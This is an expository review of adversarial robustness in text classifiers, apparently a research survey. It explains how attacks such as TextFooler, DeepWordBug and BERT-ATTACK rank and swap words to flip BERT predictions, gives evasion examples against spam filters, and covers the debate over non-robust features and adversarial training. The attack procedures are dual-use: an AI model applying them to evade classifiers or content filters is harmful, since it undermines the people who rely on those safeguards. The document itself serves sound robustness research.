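# Robust and non-robust features in neural text classifiers, and whether discarding the non-robust ones improves adversarial robustness

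## Text classifiers, the attacks on them and the measures used

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it, in a way meant to keep the correct label the same. Researchers first found the problem in image recognition, where changing pixels too slightly for people to notice can make a classifier predict a different object. Text classifiers, which sort writing into a few categories, have the same problem. They may label a film review as favourable or unfavourable, a message as spam or legitimate, or a news item as sport or business. Replacing two or three words of a review with near-synonyms, or misspelling them, will often make a classifier that was right about the original give the opposite answer.

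One explanation for this is that ordinary training rewards a classifier for using anything in the input that goes with the label, including non-robust features, which predict the label on clean text but stop doing so under some small change. If so, a classifier that discards these features should be harder to fool, and a family of defences is based on this idea. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, tried to remove them by compressing what the model retains of the text. Zhao and Mao (2022), in *Disentangled Text Representation Learning with Information-Theoretic Perspective for Adversarial Robustness*, split the model's representation into two parts and classified from one of them. Both defences withstand attacks better than an undefended classifier, but it is less clear that discarding non-robust features is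 the reason, since each method also changes other aspects of training.

### From a sentence to a label

Both defences start from BERT, a 2018 language model that learned about language in general by filling in masked words across a very large body of text. BERT first splits a sentence into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and adds a special marker at the front. Common words stay whole and rarer ones are split, so "hopelessly" becomes "hopeless" and "ly", and "monotonous" becomes "mono", "ton" and "ous". Each piece, including the marker, starts as a list of numbers, or vector, called an embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes every vector from a weighted mix of all of them. The base version has 12 layers, 768 numbers per vector and about 110 million parameters. By the last layer, the marker's vector includes information from the whole sentence, and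 Zhao and Mao use it as the sentence's representation.

A small classification layer is added on top of BERT. Writing z for the sentence vector, the layer computes one score per label, Wz + b, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Fine-tuning computes a loss of −log p(correct label) for each labelled example and adjusts W, b and usually BERT's own parameters to reduce it. Because BERT has already learned so much in pretraining, fine-tuning takes little computation. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, with a single pass over 4,459 text messages, after which it separated spam from legitimate messages with 98.75% accuracy. In ordinary fine-tuning, the loss depends only on training examples that nobody has tampered with.

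The same few datasets recur in this literature. MR and SST-2 contain short pieces of film reviews, labelled positive or negative. IMDB has whole reviews, averaging 215 words, and AG News has short news items in four topics. SNLI is used for textual entailment, in which the classifier must decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

### How TextFooler changes a prediction

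In the white-box setting, an attacker has full access to a model and can compute from its gradients which words matter most. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit text and read the predicted label and its confidence scores. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) designed the TextFooler attack for this setting in *Is BERT Really Robust?*

TextFooler begins by finding the words on which the prediction depends. It deletes each word in turn, queries the classifier on what remains, and records how far the score of the correct label falls:

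I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

Here X is the text, Y is its correct label and F_Y is the classifier's score for that label. If deleting the word changes the predicted label, the formula also adds the increase in the new label's score. TextFooler sorts the words by this number and excludes function words such as "the" and "none", which it never replaces.

TextFooler then works down the list, starting with the word at the top. It collects up to 50 of the word's nearest neighbours, using word vectors that other researchers had adjusted so that synonyms lie close together. It drops any neighbour whose cosine similarity to the original word is below 0.7 (cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and is 1 when the directions are identical), then removes candidates with a different part of speech. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and uses a separate network, the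 Universal Sentence Encoder, to turn the old and new sentences into vectors, which it compares. It drops any candidate that brings the similarity below a threshold.

The classifier then scores the sentence with each remaining candidate substituted in. If any candidates change the label, TextFooler picks the one among them that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. If none does, it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next word. This greedy search never revises an earlier substitution, so when TextFooler fails, another combination of permitted words might still have worked.

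In an SST-2 example from Zhao and Mao, a reviewer calls a film "the most hopelessly monotonous film of the year". BERT labels the review negative with a probability that rounds to 1.00. TextFooler changes only "hopelessly monotonous", to "lethally fanfare", and BERT then labels the review positive with probability 0.70. Zhao and Mao found that "hopeless" contributed most to the original prediction. The new phrase is hardly English, since it puts a noun where the sentence needs an adjective. How well such substitutions preserve meaning is a separate question.

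The attack's success depends mostly on the ranking step. When Jin and colleagues picked the words to replace at random, while changing the same share of each text, BERT's accuracy fell much less.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | After TextFooler (%) | Same share of words, picked at random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0 | 11.5 | 68.3 |
| AG News | 94.2 | 12.5 | 80.8 |
| SNLI | 89.4 | 4.0 | 59.2 |

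Hummel and colleagues found something similar in a much smaller experiment. They applied a fixed series of edits to a few spam messages (a zero for an "o", stray spaces, a polite closing phrase) without searching for effective ones, and none of the messages passed as legitimate. Attacks are also surprisingly specific to the model they target. A convolutional network correctly classified 84.1% of the IMDB reviews that Jin and colleagues had altered until BERT misclassified them. The attack transferred better on SNLI, where the two other models they tried correctly classified only 54.6% and 58.2% of BERT's adversarial examples.

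Both defence papers run their attacks through TextAttack, an open-source toolkit whose version of TextFooler differs from the published description. It sets the similarity threshold for synonyms at 0.5 because the toolkit's developers found that value in the released code, although the TextFooler paper gives 0.7. It also allows nouns to replace verbs and verbs to replace nouns. It compares sentences over a window of 15 words and skips the comparison for shorter texts.

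### Other attacks

The evaluations of these defences include several more attacks, which differ mainly in what they are allowed to change. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepWordBug, which changes characters. It scores each word by how much removing or blanking it out affects the prediction, then swaps, substitutes, deletes or inserts single letters in the top-ranked words, so that "Computer" might become "Comptuer". A classifier with a fixed dictionary has no entry for the misspelled word, and BERT breaks it into unfamiliar pieces.

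*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) combines character-level and word-level edits. Its five edits change "foolish" to "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" or "silly". In the black-box setting, the attack first finds the most important sentences, then the most important words in them, and applies to each word whichever edit lowers the classifier's confidence most.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) describes PWWS, an attack that replaces whole words. It takes synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database of English, and may also replace a name with another of the same type that occurs often in texts with other labels. For each word, PWWS finds the substitute that most reduces the probability of the correct label. It multiplies that reduction by a weight for how much the original word mattered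 to the prediction, then makes the replacements, highest product first, until the predicted label changes.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that needs no list of synonyms. It ranks words by masking each one, then feeds the unmasked sentence to an ordinary BERT and takes the most probable words at the chosen position as candidate replacements. These fit the context but may be antonyms of the original word, so for sentiment tasks the attack filters out antonyms with a dictionary. Against a BERT classifier on IMDB, it reduced accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4% while changing 4.4% of the words. TextFooler reduced accuracy to 13.6% and changed 6.1% of the words.

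All these attacks are several years old, but fine-tuned classifiers remain easy to break. Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, fine-tuned five Arabic and multilingual BERT-type models to classify the sentiment of tweets and attacked them as black boxes. Altering conjunctions cut accuracy by up to 58%, and paraphrasing whole sentences cut it by 76% on average. Inserting diacritics, the small vowel marks that Arabic writers usually leave out, caused the largest reduction, 92% for some models. That figure deserves some caution because the tweets used for fine-tuning had no diacritics. A filter that strips them might well undo much of the damage, but the losses from conjunctions and paraphrases have no such easy remedy.

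### Measuring the damage

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share that it still labels correctly after an attack has tried to change each prediction; inputs that it got wrong from the start count as wrong here too. Attack success rate is the share of initially correct predictions that the attack manages to change. Any two of the three fix the third:

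success rate = (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy

Zhang and colleagues' undefended BERT has an accuracy of 93.2% on clean SST-2 inputs and 25.3% under the TextFooler attack. Out of every 1,000 inputs, the attack therefore succeeds on 679 of the 932 that the model had classified correctly, a success rate of 72.9%. The paper reports 72.7%, probably because the attacks ran on a sample whose clean accuracy differed slightly from that of the full test set.

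The two attack measures can rank classifiers differently. Suppose an attack lowers one classifier's accuracy from 95% to 45% and another's from 80% to 40%. The first classifier is more accurate under attack, but the attack succeeds against it more often (53% of the time, compared with 50%).

Query count is the average number of times an attack queries the classifier per input. Ranking the words alone takes about one query per word, so the count grows with the length of the text. Against BERT, Jin and colleagues needed 166 queries for an average MR sentence of 20 words and 1,134 for an IMDB review. A higher count makes an attack slower and easier to notice, even if it eventually succeeds.

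All of these numbers depend on the attack and its settings as well as the classifier. On SST-2 under TextFooler, undefended BERT has an accuracy of 25.3% in Zhang and colleagues' experiments and 4.4% in Zhao and Mao's. Much of the gap probably comes from a single setting, since Zhang and colleagues let an attack change at most 15% of the words, while Zhao and Mao kept the toolkit's defaults.

### Training against attacks

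Adversarial training prepares a classifier by computing worst-case perturbations while training is under way. With θ for the model's parameters, L for the loss and Δ for the set of permitted perturbations, the aim is

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

In practice, an inner loop looks for the small change δ that most increases the current model's loss, and an outer step adjusts θ to reduce the loss at that point. The inner loop needs gradients, but words are discrete, so researchers usually add δ to the word embeddings, which are continuous. The perturbed embeddings may not correspond to actual words.

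Adversarial data augmentation is a simpler method that runs an attack such as TextFooler on the training texts in advance, adds the successful adversarial examples to the training set with their correct labels, and trains a new model on the mixture. The added examples are real text, but they exploit the weaknesses of the attacked model and are not updated as the new model changes.

The literature often uses "adversarial training" to mean either adversarial training or data augmentation. Jin and colleagues use the term for augmentation: they added TextFooler's examples to the training data and trained BERT again from scratch. Accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI, so the retrained classifier still got most inputs wrong under the same attack. Alajmi and colleagues likewise found that what they call adversarial training made their models more resilient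 overall, but character-level noise remained a problem.

### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

The defences that try to remove non-robust features state their aims in the terms of information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is. For a label Y with probabilities p(y) it is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

in bits; natural logarithms give the same quantity in nats, with one bit equal to about 0.693 nats. If half of all reviews are positive, the label has an entropy of 1 bit, the content of one fair yes-or-no question. If 90% are positive, a guess is usually right and the entropy is only 0.469 bits.

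Mutual information, I(U;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|U), is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. Suppose the reviews are again balanced and U is a yes-or-no feature, such as whether a review contains a word of praise, that matches the label 90% of the time in either class. The label has 1 bit of entropy before U is known and 0.469 bits after, because the odds are then 90 to 10 one way or the other. The feature therefore carries 0.531 bits about the label. Zhao and Mao write mutual information as the average of log p(u,y)/(p(u)p(y)), which shows that it is symmetric and that it is zero when the two variables are independent.

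Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log₂ [P(y)/Q(y)]

It is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are identical. For P = (0.9, 0.1) and Q = (0.5, 0.5) it comes to 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2, or 0.531 bits. In the other direction, D(Q‖P) is 0.737, so this is no ordinary distance. That 0.531 turns up twice is no coincidence, because mutual information is the average divergence between what one believes about a variable after seeing the other and what one believed before. Zhang and colleagues use this identity for the input text X and its compressed representation T:

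I(X;T) = average over X of D( P(T|X) ‖ P(T) )

The sum has a few terms for one binary feature, but nobody can compute it exactly for a representation of a hundred or more continuous numbers. Both defences therefore use bounds, or estimates from an auxiliary network.

Mutual information also doesn't depend on whether a feature usually matches the label or its opposite. If an attacker flips U in every review, so that it matches the label only 10% of the time, a classifier that relies on U goes from mostly right to mostly wrong. I(U;Y) is still 0.531 bits, because anyone who knows to invert U can predict the label as well as before.

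## Why predictive but brittle features would make a classifier vulnerable

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial examples arise because classifiers use patterns that predict the label on new examples but that a tiny change can reverse. The word-of-praise feature is a small example, since it predicts the label until an attacker flips it. On this account, using such patterns is not a defect in the classifier, whereas many researchers had blamed adversarial examples on model defects caused by overfitting or by the geometry of data with very many dimensions. The paper's argument and nearly all the evidence for it come from images.

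### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that takes an input and returns a number. For example, f could be the brightness of one pixel, a measure of how furry an animal looks, or the output of a unit deep inside a network. They work with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and scale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1.

A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it correlates with the label on ordinary data:

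E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

Here E is the average over the data. A useful feature is also γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if a correlation of at least γ remains after the worst change that the attacker may make:

E[ inf over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

Δ(x) is the perturbation set, which for a text would be the permitted rewordings, and "inf" is the lowest value the attacker can reach on each input separately. A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0, so under the worst permitted changes it indicates the wrong class on average.

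Let the word-of-praise feature be +1 when such a word is present and −1 when it is absent. It matches the label in 90% of reviews, so its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An attacker who can flip it in any review does the most damage by flipping it only where it matches the label. The feature then never matches, so its worst-case correlation with the label is −1 and it is non-robust. If the attacker can flip it in only a quarter of the reviews where it matches, the correlation falls to 0.35 and the feature is robust. Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on the perturbation set as much as on the feature.

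### How the two losses treat a brittle feature

In this framework a classifier adds up its features, each multiplied by a weight w, and predicts the sign of the total. Ilyas and colleagues use a simple loss that falls as the total agrees more with the label. When the classes are balanced it comes to

loss = −Σ w · E[ y · f(x) ]

Increasing the weight on a feature lowers this loss at a rate equal to the feature's usefulness, regardless of its other properties. Training therefore gives a feature with usefulness 0.8 the same weight whether an attacker can flip it on every example or on none. The logarithmic loss used in ordinary fine-tuning is more complicated, but it also depends only on unmodified examples.

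The adversarial loss replaces each example's loss with the highest value that a permitted change can produce. For a classifier with one feature and a positive weight w, this loss is −w times the worst-case correlation. If an attacker can always flip the word-of-praise feature, the adversarial loss is w, so any reliance on the feature raises the loss and training reduces the weight. With several features, the attacker has to find one change that works against all of them, which can be harder than attacking each alone. For this reason, Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial training as stopping a classifier from learning a non-robust *combination* of features.

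### One strong feature and a thousand weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) showed in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* how this could happen in a simple artificial dataset. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label with probability p, and many weak ones, which follow a normal distribution with mean η times the label and variance 1. For example, p could be 0.95 and η 0.1, with 1,000 weak features.

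One weak feature is nearly worthless alone, since its sign matches the label only 54% of the time. The average of all 1,000 weak features has the same mean, 0.1 times the label, but its standard deviation is only 1/√1000, or about 0.032. The average has the wrong sign only when it is more than 3.16 standard deviations from its mean, so a classifier that predicts the label from its sign is right 99.92% of the time.

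If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.2 against the label, the average moves from 0.1 times the label to −0.1 times the label, and the same classifier is right 0.08% of the time. Each shift is small compared with the random variation in that feature. But the random variation differs from feature to feature, so averaging cancels it and leaves the shift, which is the same in all of them.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives a formula that connects this to the definitions. When a feature is a weighted sum of the inputs, its worst-case correlation is its usefulness minus the largest change that the attacker can make to it, measured in units of its own standard deviation. An attacker who can move every input by up to 0.2 has these effects:

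| Feature | Usefulness | Worst-case correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| One weak feature | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Average of 1,000 weak features | 0.95 | −0.95 |

The average is the most useful feature in the table and the least robust. Tsipras and colleagues prove that relying on such features limits the robustness of any highly accurate classifier. If an attacker can shift the features by 2η, a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has accuracy of at most δ · p/(1 − p) under attack. With p = 0.95, a clean accuracy of 99% allows at most 19% under attack, and 99.92% allows at most about 1.5%. To be right more than 95% of the time, a classifier has to predict against the strong feature when the weak ones disagree with it, and an attacker can create that disagreement in inputs where the strong feature is correct. A classifier that uses only the strong feature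 is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that, for slightly more informative weak features, a standard linear method trained on the ordinary loss has less than 1% accuracy under attack, while the same method trained on the adversarial loss reaches 95% by using only the strong feature.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) object in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* that the shifted inputs in this example are not proper adversarial examples under their definition. With the numbers above, an input whose strong feature is +1 and whose weak features average −0.1 belongs to class −1 with odds of about 25 million to one, so the attacker has nearly turned it into a member of the other class. A person can confirm that an altered photograph still shows a dog, but can't check the class of the artificial data this way.

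*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) disputes the wider claim that robustness must reduce accuracy, arguing that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. Predictive but brittle features can still explain adversarial examples without this trade-off. Ilyas and colleagues describe a dataset on which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training still finds one that is accurate and brittle.

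Tsipras and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The ordinarily trained classifier gave some weight even to pixels very weakly related to the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored them. The researchers could also make a classifier robust without adversarial training by giving it only the pixels that correlated fairly well with the label, which shows that discarding features can work. As they added more pixels back, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

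### Training on images that hold only one kind of feature

A deep network has no such list of features to remove, so Ilyas and colleagues changed the training images instead. Most of their experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as birds, cats and trucks. Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes small steps along the model's gradient and pulls the image back whenever the total change exceeds a limit. They measure the change by its L2 norm, the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and use limits of 0.25 and 0.5.

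To build a "robustified" training set, they first trained a classifier adversarially and treated the values in its last layer before the output as the features it uses. For each training image, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same last-layer values as the original. They gave the adjusted image the original's label. The features that the adversarially trained classifier uses should predict the label about as well as before. Any other features come from the random starting image and should have no relation to the label.

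As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinarily trained classifier instead of the adversarially trained one. They then trained new classifiers on each set in the ordinary way and tested them on the original test images.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Under attack, limit 0.25 (%) | Under attack, limit 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary, robustified set | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
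| Ordinary, control set | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |

The classifier trained on the robustified set correctly classified nearly half of the test images under the weaker attack, even though its training included no attacks. The control set was rewritten in the same way, but training on it produced no robustness, so the rewriting alone can't explain the result. Different network architectures showed the same pattern, which makes it unlikely that the images just encoded the first model's parameters.

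Still, the robustified set recovers only part of what adversarial training achieves. Ilyas and colleagues attribute some of the shortfall to the difference between rewritten and real photographs. Under the weaker attack, accuracy was 62.5% on test images rewritten in the same way and about 48% on real ones. They also acknowledge that the procedure resembles distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. Making the robust data required a network that had already been adversarially trained.

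The opposite experiment tested whether a classifier can work from non-robust features alone. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class at random, used PGD with a limit of 0.5 to make an ordinary classifier predict that class, and labelled the altered image with the target. To a person, the labels look like nonsense, such as "truck" on a picture of a bird. A new classifier trained on this random-label set still got 63.3% of the original, correctly labelled test images right, compared with 10% for guessing. The figure was 87.9% on a version of the larger ImageNet collection with nine broad classes.

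Some of that success may have come from robust features. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain how, using the example of a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random labels make the feature uncorrelated with the label, but an attack towards "cat" raises it slightly and an attack towards "dog" lowers it slightly. The feature is robust because these changes are far too small to flip it, yet a new model could still learn from them. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured the effect by training a linear classifier on the random-label set using only ten features that he could prove to be robust. It classified 23.5% of the test images correctly. Nonlinear robust features might account for more.

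A fixed-label set avoids this problem. Each class's target is the next class in the list, so all the birds are labelled "cat" and all the deer "dog". Because bird shapes reliably go with the label "cat", a classifier that learned from shapes would call real birds cats. Relying on robust features would therefore lower accuracy on the test set. The new classifier still labelled 43.7% of the test images correctly, and 64.4% on the ImageNet version. Goh's linear classifier scored 6.8% on CIFAR-10, which is below chance, and he found no sign of leakage.

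Ilyas and colleagues also found that the classifier gave the shifted label, the one it would choose if it relied on shapes, for 16.2% of the test images. When they built the same set by attacking an adversarially trained classifier, whose non-robust features are presumably much weaker, the proportions reversed, with 5.8% of predictions correct and 65.5% matching the shifted label. So a network can learn from changes that people can barely see and use what it learned to classify unaltered photographs, even when plainly visible features suggest a different label.

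Eric Wallace's *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* suggests another explanation, distillation, in which a second model recovers the first model's behaviour from the altered images and their labels. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the second model can't be copying parameters, because the experiments work across architectures. They add that if it is copying the features the first model uses, that is their own hypothesis. Their reply seems right on this point, since copied features would not produce correct answers on new photographs unless they predicted the label there.

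### Why attacks transfer

An adversarial example made for one model often fools another model trained separately on different examples of the same task. The feature argument explains why: the brittle patterns are in the data, so any model trained on the data is likely to learn them. This transfer would be surprising if adversarial examples came only from accidents of a particular training run. In the artificial dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, every ordinarily trained classifier relies on the weak features, so the same shift fools them all.

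Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on a fixed-label set made with a ResNet-50, a common image network. An architecture that did well on the original test images had evidently learned the ResNet-50's non-robust features. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples also fooled those architectures most often when the architectures had ordinary training. This result matched a specific prediction, though five architectures are a small sample.

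By the same reasoning, attacks that transfer poorly between models can count against the explanation. For instance, most of the IMDB reviews that Jin and colleagues altered to fool BERT did not fool a convolutional network. Most of those attacks may have exploited weaknesses peculiar to BERT, or the two networks may differ too much to use the same features.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

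Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, tried to make adversarial examples that contain no feature of the target class. He trained a victim network and ten others like it from different random starting points. His attack changes an image so that the victim predicts the target class while the other ten still predict the correct one. A feature of the target class should also affect the other ten networks, so the attack avoids such features.

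The resulting images fooled the victim 99.3% of the time and a freshly trained network only 1.7% of the time. Ordinary PGD images fooled them 99.9% and 82.5% of the time, respectively. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-label experiment with both kinds of image.

| Images in the fixed-label set | Correct label on test images (%) | Shifted label on test images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 33.2 | 27.3 |
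| Nakkiran's attack | 2.8 | 70.8 |

A classifier trained on Nakkiran's images learned to label birds "cat", as a person would have. The perturbations had fooled one network but contained nothing that another could use. Nakkiran limited the total change to each image to 2.5, five times the limit Ilyas and colleagues used, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. When the limit applied to each pixel instead, even a classifier trained on ordinary PGD images learned the shifted label (40.4%) better than the correct one (23.7%), so the apparent preference for non-robust features in the original experiment is not universal.

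Nakkiran also showed that a network can be brittle even when the data contain no brittle patterns. His artificial images are either all white (+1) or all black (−1), with slight pixel noise and wrong labels on 10% of them. A simple classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, and changes of 0.01 per pixel were then enough to fool it. The same network was robust when he stopped training after one pass through the data, so reducing overfitting fixed the brittleness without removing any features.

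In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the dataset alone causes them. They argue that fixing the bugs would still leave classifiers vulnerable, because useful non-robust features exist and standard attacks exploit them. They add that Nakkiran's images do not transfer between models, and that training on them does not produce a classifier that generalises, which fits the link they had already found between these two properties. This is a fair defence of the paper, but it makes the claim weaker than the title and does not settle how much robustness a defender would gain by removing the features.

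### What counts as a non-robust feature

The formal definition of a non-robust feature is looser than the idea behind it. Goh points out that mixing a robust, useful feature with a brittle, useless one can produce a useful, non-robust feature. Suppose that r has usefulness 0.9 and no attack can change it, while n is pure noise that an attacker can shift by 2 in either direction. If r and n are uncorrelated, the mixture (r + n)/√2 has usefulness 0.64 and a worst-case correlation of −0.78. The mixture therefore counts as non-robust, although all its predictive information comes from r. A defence that discarded the whole mixture would lose that information, which it could keep by dropping only n.

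Engstrom and colleagues accept that the definition permits such mixtures but argue that they can't explain the result of the fixed-label experiment. An attack on the mixture would change only n and leave r matching the original class, so a classifier trained on the set would learn to give the shifted label. The actual classifier gave the correct label more often than the shifted one. Nakkiran objects to the definition more broadly. He calls it vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features under it, and because each robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the real data and differs only on other inputs.

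Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether non-robust features are useful beyond learning from labels. They reason that a pattern that carries real information about images should also help a network that learns without labels. They tested three ways of doing this: matching two altered versions of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They trained networks with each method, and with ordinary classification, on images containing only robust or only non-robust features. They then added a linear classifier to each network and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones, although the non-robust features had worked well for ordinary classification. Attacks also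 transferred well between architectures trained with labels but poorly between learning methods.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training. This changes our understanding of what the features are, but it weakens the explanation of vulnerability less than the paper's title suggests. Such shortcuts are useful to a classifier trained on labels, and an attacker can exploit them as easily as "real" features.

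Their other finding gives more reason to doubt that removing features will make a classifier robust. They used AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, to test classifiers trained on robustified images, and allowed each pixel to change by up to 4/255. One classifier's accuracy was only 12.4%, and the accuracy of networks that had learned without labels was close to zero. Li and colleagues infer that robust features are not enough to make a model robust and that the model has weaknesses of its own.

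### Separating features from bugs

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, by Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), tries to distinguish the two kinds of adversarial example. They reproduced the main results of Ilyas and colleagues, with 62.0% for the random-label set and 33.4% for the fixed-label set, and confirmed that networks learn almost nothing from Nakkiran's kind of image. They then trained four copies of each attacked network from different random starting points. For every successful attack, they measured how far the copies' average prediction moved between the original and the altered image, and divided this by the usual distance between real images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the copies' average prediction moved about as far as it would for a real change of class, so the attack has probably manipulated a feature of the data. A score near 0 means that the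 prediction hardly moved, and Crawford and colleagues call such a case an adversarial bug.

The mix of bugs and features depended on the strength of the attack against an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network. When pixels could change by 1/255, 64.3% of the successful attacks scored below 0.1. The share was 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. The smallest changes are often enough to exploit a bug, but when larger changes are possible, PGD mostly finds features. The score is an indirect measure because it assumes that copies of a network rely on the same features, and Crawford and colleagues expect no sharp boundary between bugs and features. It still gives an estimate of the proportions, which the earlier debate lacked.

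They also used this measure to examine why training on robustified data protects so little against strong attacks. In their replication, the classifier trained on robustified images was 42.2% accurate at 3/255 and 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 83.2% and 61.6% for adversarial training. If robust features left classifiers unprotected against bugs, as Li and colleagues' inference would suggest, most of the successful attacks should have been bugs. But at 8/255, fewer than 10% of the successful attacks scored below 0.1. The new classifier used non-robust features even though its training images came from a network that mostly avoided them.

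Crawford and colleagues explain this by entanglement. They cite Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon's *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) among the evidence that the features of adversarially trained networks are closely entangled with those of ordinary networks, and that a network can build robust features from many useful non-robust ones. For example, suppose eleven cues all agree with the label and an attacker can flip any two. Each cue is non-robust because the attacker can flip it, but a majority vote of the eleven is always correct. Discarding every non-robust cue would leave nothing to vote with. However, a network trained on data that preserve the vote can just as well learn to rely on only one or two of the cues.

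### From the explanation to a defence

The text defences also assume that if classifiers are vulnerable because they use non-robust features, a classifier that cannot use them should be harder to fool. The MNIST and robustified-image experiments both support this inference to some degree, but it holds only if a defence can separate the features to be discarded from those to be kept. In the MNIST experiment, that meant leaving out some pixels. Inside a deep network, however, robust features may consist of non-robust ones, and a useful feature may be mixed with noise that makes it brittle. The defence also needs a way to tell the two kinds apart. Usefulness on clean data cannot distinguish them, because a robust and a non-robust feature can have the same correlation and mutual information with the label. The defence has to rely on attacks or on some other property associated with robustness.

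The inference also requires that no other cause of vulnerability dominates. If most successful attacks exploit bugs, a classifier could lose all its non-robust features and remain nearly as easy to fool. Possible bugs include overfitting, as in Nakkiran's black and white images, and superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that superposition is a major contributor to adversarial examples and perhaps the primary cause, but notes that researchers still have no consensus on the mechanism.

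Because brittle features are not the only cause of vulnerability, a defence can work without making features less brittle. Crawford and colleagues trained networks with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for parameters whose loss stays low when they are changed slightly. The networks became harder to fool, at least by very small changes. Accuracy under the weakest attack rose from 66.5% to 79.1%, and the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.1 fell from 64.3% to 27.8%. But their features remained as brittle as before. The average change needed to manipulate them stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training.

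## What a non-robust feature is when the input is words

Ilyas and colleagues define a non-robust feature for any set of permitted perturbations, so the same definition applies to text. For images, this set usually contains every image within a small numerical distance of the original. Words can't be changed by similarly small amounts, since a word either stays the same or becomes a different word. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *SALMAN* that replacing a word with a synonym can cause a disproportionately large jump in the numbers that represent it. A small numerical limit therefore does not correspond to a small change in wording.

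### Permitted changes as a list

*Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin et al., 2021) gives a definition that covers both images and text. An altered input x' is an adversarial example for x if the classifier misclassifies it and d(x, x') is within a limit, where d is any measure of difference that suits the data. If d is the distance between pixel values, this is the usual definition for images. For text, the paper uses two measures: the distance between the averaged word vectors of the two texts, and the difference between the log-probabilities that a language model assigns to them.

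The attacks in this literature mostly define the set by listing permitted replacements for each word. Filters or a cap on the number of changes limit how the attacker may combine them. The set is finite but can be very large. In a 20-word sentence with 50 candidates per word, there are about 142 million ways to change exactly three words, before any filter applies. The worst-case correlation in the definition is then the lowest value that any text in the set produces.

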